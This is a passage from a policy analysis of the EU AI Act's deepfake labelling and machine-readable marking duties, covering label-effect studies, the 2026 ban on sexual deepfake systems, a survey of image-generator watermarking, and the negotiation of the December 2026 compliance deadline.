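- A visual label has the capital letters "AI" as its main element. Deployers may use a free EU icon, which comes in a basic version and in versions with the word "generated" or "modified", or design an equivalent.
- People must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. It should be part of the content or appear on top of it.
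- A deepfake video needs the label at the beginning and after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals.
- Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start, in the language of the recording or in English.
- For text, the label can go near the headline.

The repeated labels go beyond the Council's paragraph 3a and help viewers who join a broadcast late.

Artistic and satirical works have more freedom over where the notice appears. A cinema can put it on the ticket, and a website can show it beside the video. A mark in the opening credits would be enough for the comedy sketch. The code also mentions end credits, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement that people receive the notice no later than their first exposure to the deepfake.

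### Whether labels change what people believe

The European Commission tested icon designs on people in several member states. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with an added word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and understand. That is a good reason to choose an icon with a word, though people who notice and understand a label may still believe the video.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), participants in three online experiments watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, in some cases after a warning that the video was fake. Many used the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who believed the warning. This suggests that even a prominent label would undo only part of the damage to a politician whose voice had been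 cloned.

Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". The second experiment found that the effect arose because participants assumed AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

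That assumption would often be right under the Act's rule for text, because an article that an editor has properly checked needs no label. It would be wrong for many deepfakes, because an honest company video with a synthetic presenter gets the same two-letter label as a fabricated confession. The code's drafters write that the label is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness, but the participants in Altay and Gilardi's study treated it as a sign of both.

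Labels also depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. Kovalchuk (2026) points out in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that much of the disinformation aimed at Europe comes from Russia and China, whose governments the Act cannot directly deter. The Act is also almost impossible to enforce against someone who runs a modified version of a publicly downloadable (open-weight) model on their own computers. If viewers come to expect labels on fakes, they may even trust an unlabelled fake more.

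### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfake systems

Labelling a sexual deepfake does not prevent the harm, because the victim suffers even if every viewer knows that the image is fake. Spain proposed using the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, to ban AI systems that produce such images. In the February comments collected in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, while Finland feared that new prohibitions would delay the package. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*, France and Spain prevailed with German and Slovak support, and the ban went into the mandate that Coreper approved on 13 March. The Council's compromise text of 30 April justifies the ban on the grounds that such images are a form of sexual violence, especially against women, and that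 "nudification" apps have spread. It bans systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. It also bans deployers from using AI for this purpose. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out private individuals, so the rules for providers, alongside criminal law, matter most against someone who makes such images at home. By agreeing to the ban, governments that had relied on disclosure for deepfakes in 2022 accepted that disclosure cannot prevent the harm some of them cause.

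## Machine-readable marking and the 2026 delay

Unlike a visible label, a machine-readable mark comes from the company whose software made the picture, and a platform or newsroom can check for it automatically. The general approach that the Council adopted in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, did not require one. Under that text, a company could have sold an image generator in the EU without doing anything to make its output recognisable. In June 2023, Parliament wanted providers of generative models to comply with the chatbot notice, but it did not ask them to mark what the models produced either.

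### The Spanish Presidency's proposal

The Spanish Presidency proposed a marking duty in its note to Coreper of 17 October 2023, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The duty was among new rules for foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run. Providers of systems that generate output would have to ensure that the output was detectable as artificial. The Presidency briefly cited the "possible impact on the information ecosystem" as its reason. It probably meant the "massive disinformation" it had mentioned earlier in the same annex as a danger of the most capable models.

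The Presidency wanted technical solutions that were "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as the state of the art allowed. It also wanted "technology neutral" wording, because no technique for marking machine-generated text was yet established. Standards or voluntary codes, perhaps recognised by the Commission, would supply the details. This was sensible, since a law that prescribed one technique in 2023 might have been out of date before it applied. But it also meant that companies would not know exactly what to build until those standards or codes existed, and by 2026 that had become an argument for giving them more time.

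### What Article 50(2) requires

The negotiators moved the duty into the transparency article and kept the Presidency's four adjectives. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. The duty covers text, audio, images and video, despite the Presidency's doubts about text. What counts as feasible depends partly on cost and the limitations of each type of content, which should help providers of text generators in particular.

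Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. For example, a spell-checker that corrects the commas in a letter does not have to add a machine-readable mark to it. The paragraph also exempts systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, but does not include the safeguards for third parties that the Council had attached to the chatbot exception.

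The marking duty covers far more content than the deepfake label. An AI-made cartoon of a prime minister needs no label, but the generator still has to mark the file. The duty has no exception for art or satire and needs none, because an invisible mark does not change how the audience sees the work.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that the duty applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model is therefore responsible for the marks, even if it has no access to the model's inner workings. Providers of free and open-source systems are not exempt.

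### How marks and detectors work

Rijsbosch and colleagues describe three ways to make an image recognisable to software:

- Metadata is text stored in the file next to the picture, such as the name of the generator. It is easy to add, but anyone can delete it, and social media platforms often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.
- A watermark is a change to the pixels that people cannot see but a matching detector can. A simple version alters the last binary digit of some colour values. Image generators that start from random noise can also build a pattern into the noise.
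- A fingerprint adds nothing to the picture. The provider computes a short code from the image and stores it in a database, so that software can later look for a match.

Many companies use C2PA, an industry standard that adds a cryptographic signature to a file's metadata. The signature reveals tampering but does not stop anyone from deleting the metadata, so the techniques work best in combination. Suppose someone posts an AI-generated photograph of a flooded town on a platform that strips metadata. The signed record is gone, but a newsroom may still find the watermark, and the watermark or a fingerprint can lead back to the original record. A determined person may be able to damage the watermark too, so the absence of a mark never proves that a picture is real.

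A watermark is also useless to anyone without the right detector. When Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote, Google had released a detection tool for its watermark, but Meta had not.

Text has less room for a hidden signal. A generator can slightly favour certain words, creating a pattern that a detector can measure, but a short answer contains too few words for reliable detection, and paraphrasing can erase the pattern.

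### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators, which they found through Google, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, usually one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then searched the files, the documentation and any available code for marks. Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38%, used some form of machine-readable marking.

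| Type of system | Tested | With marking |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| Product that uses another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 |
| Open models running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that do not disclose whose model they use | 15 | 3 |

The 38% figure includes systems with weak marking. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images, and 12 used metadata, which is easy to remove. Only Google's Gemini combined metadata with an invisible watermark. Marks also get lost between the model maker and the app. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermark in some of their models, but the researchers could not find it in many of the apps built on those companies' models. None of this was illegal at the time, because the duty did not yet apply. The figures may have risen since.

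The companies' own detectors also have gaps. Journalists ran 243 tests for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven of the providers they looked at did not appear to have a public detector for their own output. Of those that did, only one had a detector that recognised all of its own generator's images. Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable but does not expressly require providers to offer the public a detector.

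### Six months, three months or four

The Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed in November 2025, would have given providers with a generator on the market before 2 August 2026 six more months, until 2 February 2027, to comply with Article 50(2). Coreper kept that date in the Council's mandate of 13 March 2026. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026.

On 17 April the Cypriot Presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept a "slightly shorter" period. Its note, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), did not suggest a date or name any government that objected. The ambassadors gave the Presidency that flexibility on 22 April.

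The trilogue of 28 April still failed, but probably not because of marking. Two days later, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) described how Parliament had nearly accepted and then rejected a package on AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Presidency asked the ambassadors for more room to negotiate on that dispute and on the ban on sexual deepfake systems, but it already had the room it needed on the marking date.

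The negotiators settled on 2 December 2026 at the next trilogue, on 6 and 7 May. In recital 38 of the adopted regulation, Parliament and the Council describe a transitional period of four months, which matches the dates. Some summaries mistakenly report a cut to three months, which was Parliament's proposal. The Council therefore gave up two of the three months in dispute.

| Text | Deadline for older systems | Extra time |
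|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 2 February 2027 | Six months |
| Council mandate, March 2026 | 2 February 2027 | Six months |
| Parliament's position, March 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Three months |
| Adopted regulation, July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Four months |

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The marking duty began to apply six days later, on 2 August. If the regulation had entered into force a week or more later, older generators would have had to comply from 2 August, at least until it did.

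### Two image generators

Suppose one company launches an image generator in the EU in June 2026 and a competitor launches a similar one in September. On 15 October, a customer asks both for a photograph of a burning oil tanker. The competitor must mark its picture, because the duty has applied to its generator since launch. The first company can lawfully leave its picture unmarked, because it has until 2 December to comply.

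The new Article 111(4), which contains the delay, does not mention pictures that a generator made before the deadline, so the unmarked tanker picture can presumably stay in circulation indefinitely. If the customer was a news site and published the picture as if it were real, it owed its readers a visible label whichever generator it had used, because the delay did not affect deployers.

The legislators did not address what happens if the June generator received a new model in October. Under the amended rules for high-risk systems, a significant design change ends the transitional treatment, but Article 111(4) has no such condition. The provider could argue that it was still the same product, and an authority could reply that the new model made it a new system. The question now matters only for output generated before 2 December.

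The 2026 amendments generally put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of supervising a generator if the same company, or another in its group, also developed the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office also supervises generators built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including small apps that run on other companies' models.

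This gives the national authorities the harder job, because most of the small apps that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested did not mark their images. Excluding the systems on Hugging Face, only three of the 40 products came from a provider listed in an EU country.

### Whether older systems needed more time

The best argument for the delay is that official guidance came late. The Commission had ordered studies on marking text, audio, and images and video to inform the code of practice. It published them on 8 May 2026 (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). An independent expert had finished one of them, its *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026), in October 2025, about seven months earlier. The final code followed in June, and the guidelines only in July.

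Refitting an existing product also costs more than designing a new one with marks built in. The provider may have to change how the system generates images and test it again. If it depends on another company's model, it may have to wait for that company to make the change or add its own marks afterwards. The legislators wrote in recital 38 that they wanted to give providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

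However, providers had known about the duty since 2024, and Article 50(2) already allows for cost and technical limits. A company that used a good, affordable technique in August would have had a reasonable defence even if the code later recommended a better one. Eight of the ten companies with their own models had introduced some marking well before the code existed. The delay also favoured companies already on the market over newcomers, who had to comply from their first day.

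A few extra months were reasonable for a small app maker waiting for its supplier, but much less reasonable for a large company that controlled its own model. The legislators gave both the same deadline. Parliament was right to press for a shorter delay, because nobody can reliably mark pictures that have already spread.

### Who approves the codes of practice

Article 50(7) covers codes of practice on marking and labelling. Under the 2024 law, the Commission could approve such a code through an implementing act, which a committee of member-state representatives votes on. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to drop this step and assess the codes itself.

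The member states' governments would have lost their vote, but the Council of the EU, in its mandate, wanted "the Commission and the Board" to assess the codes, which would have given them a say in the decision through the AI Board. The Council also wanted the assessment to cover deployers' labels as well as providers' marks. Parliament left the decision to the Commission but made the assessment compulsory.

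The final paragraph combines these positions. The Commission must assess each code for both marks and labels, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The governments can therefore advise but not veto. They regain their committee vote only if the Commission finds a code inadequate and proposes binding rules in its place.

In recital 41, Parliament and the Council of the European Union justify the simpler procedure by citing the codes' "limited legal effect". The codes give no presumption of conformity, so an authority does not have to assume that a company complies with the law because it follows one. The Commission's favourable assessment makes a signatory's position much stronger, but an authority can still find that the signatory has broken the law.

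### What providers promise in the code

According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news metadata, companies that sign the code of June 2026 must keep existing metadata marks, including those of other companies, when users feed marked content into their systems. This applies as far as it is technically feasible and open standards make the marks recognisable. For example, if someone uploads a marked portrait to a second generator and asks for a new background, the first generator's mark should remain.

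Signatories' terms and conditions must also forbid users to deliberately strip metadata from AI-generated content. This gives providers a clear reason to close the accounts of customers who systematically remove marks, but it will not stop anyone who intends to deceive, and it does not address platforms that strip metadata automatically. An optional measure covers information about where content came from. IPTC reads the code as encouraging publishers who want to add this information to store it in C2PA records.

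The transitional period ended on 2 December 2026, and the marking duty now applies to generators in the EU whenever they were launched. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, so an authority or a journalist can repeat their test. An image without a mark would now suggest a breach, although the software cannot find watermarks if companies keep the detectors private.
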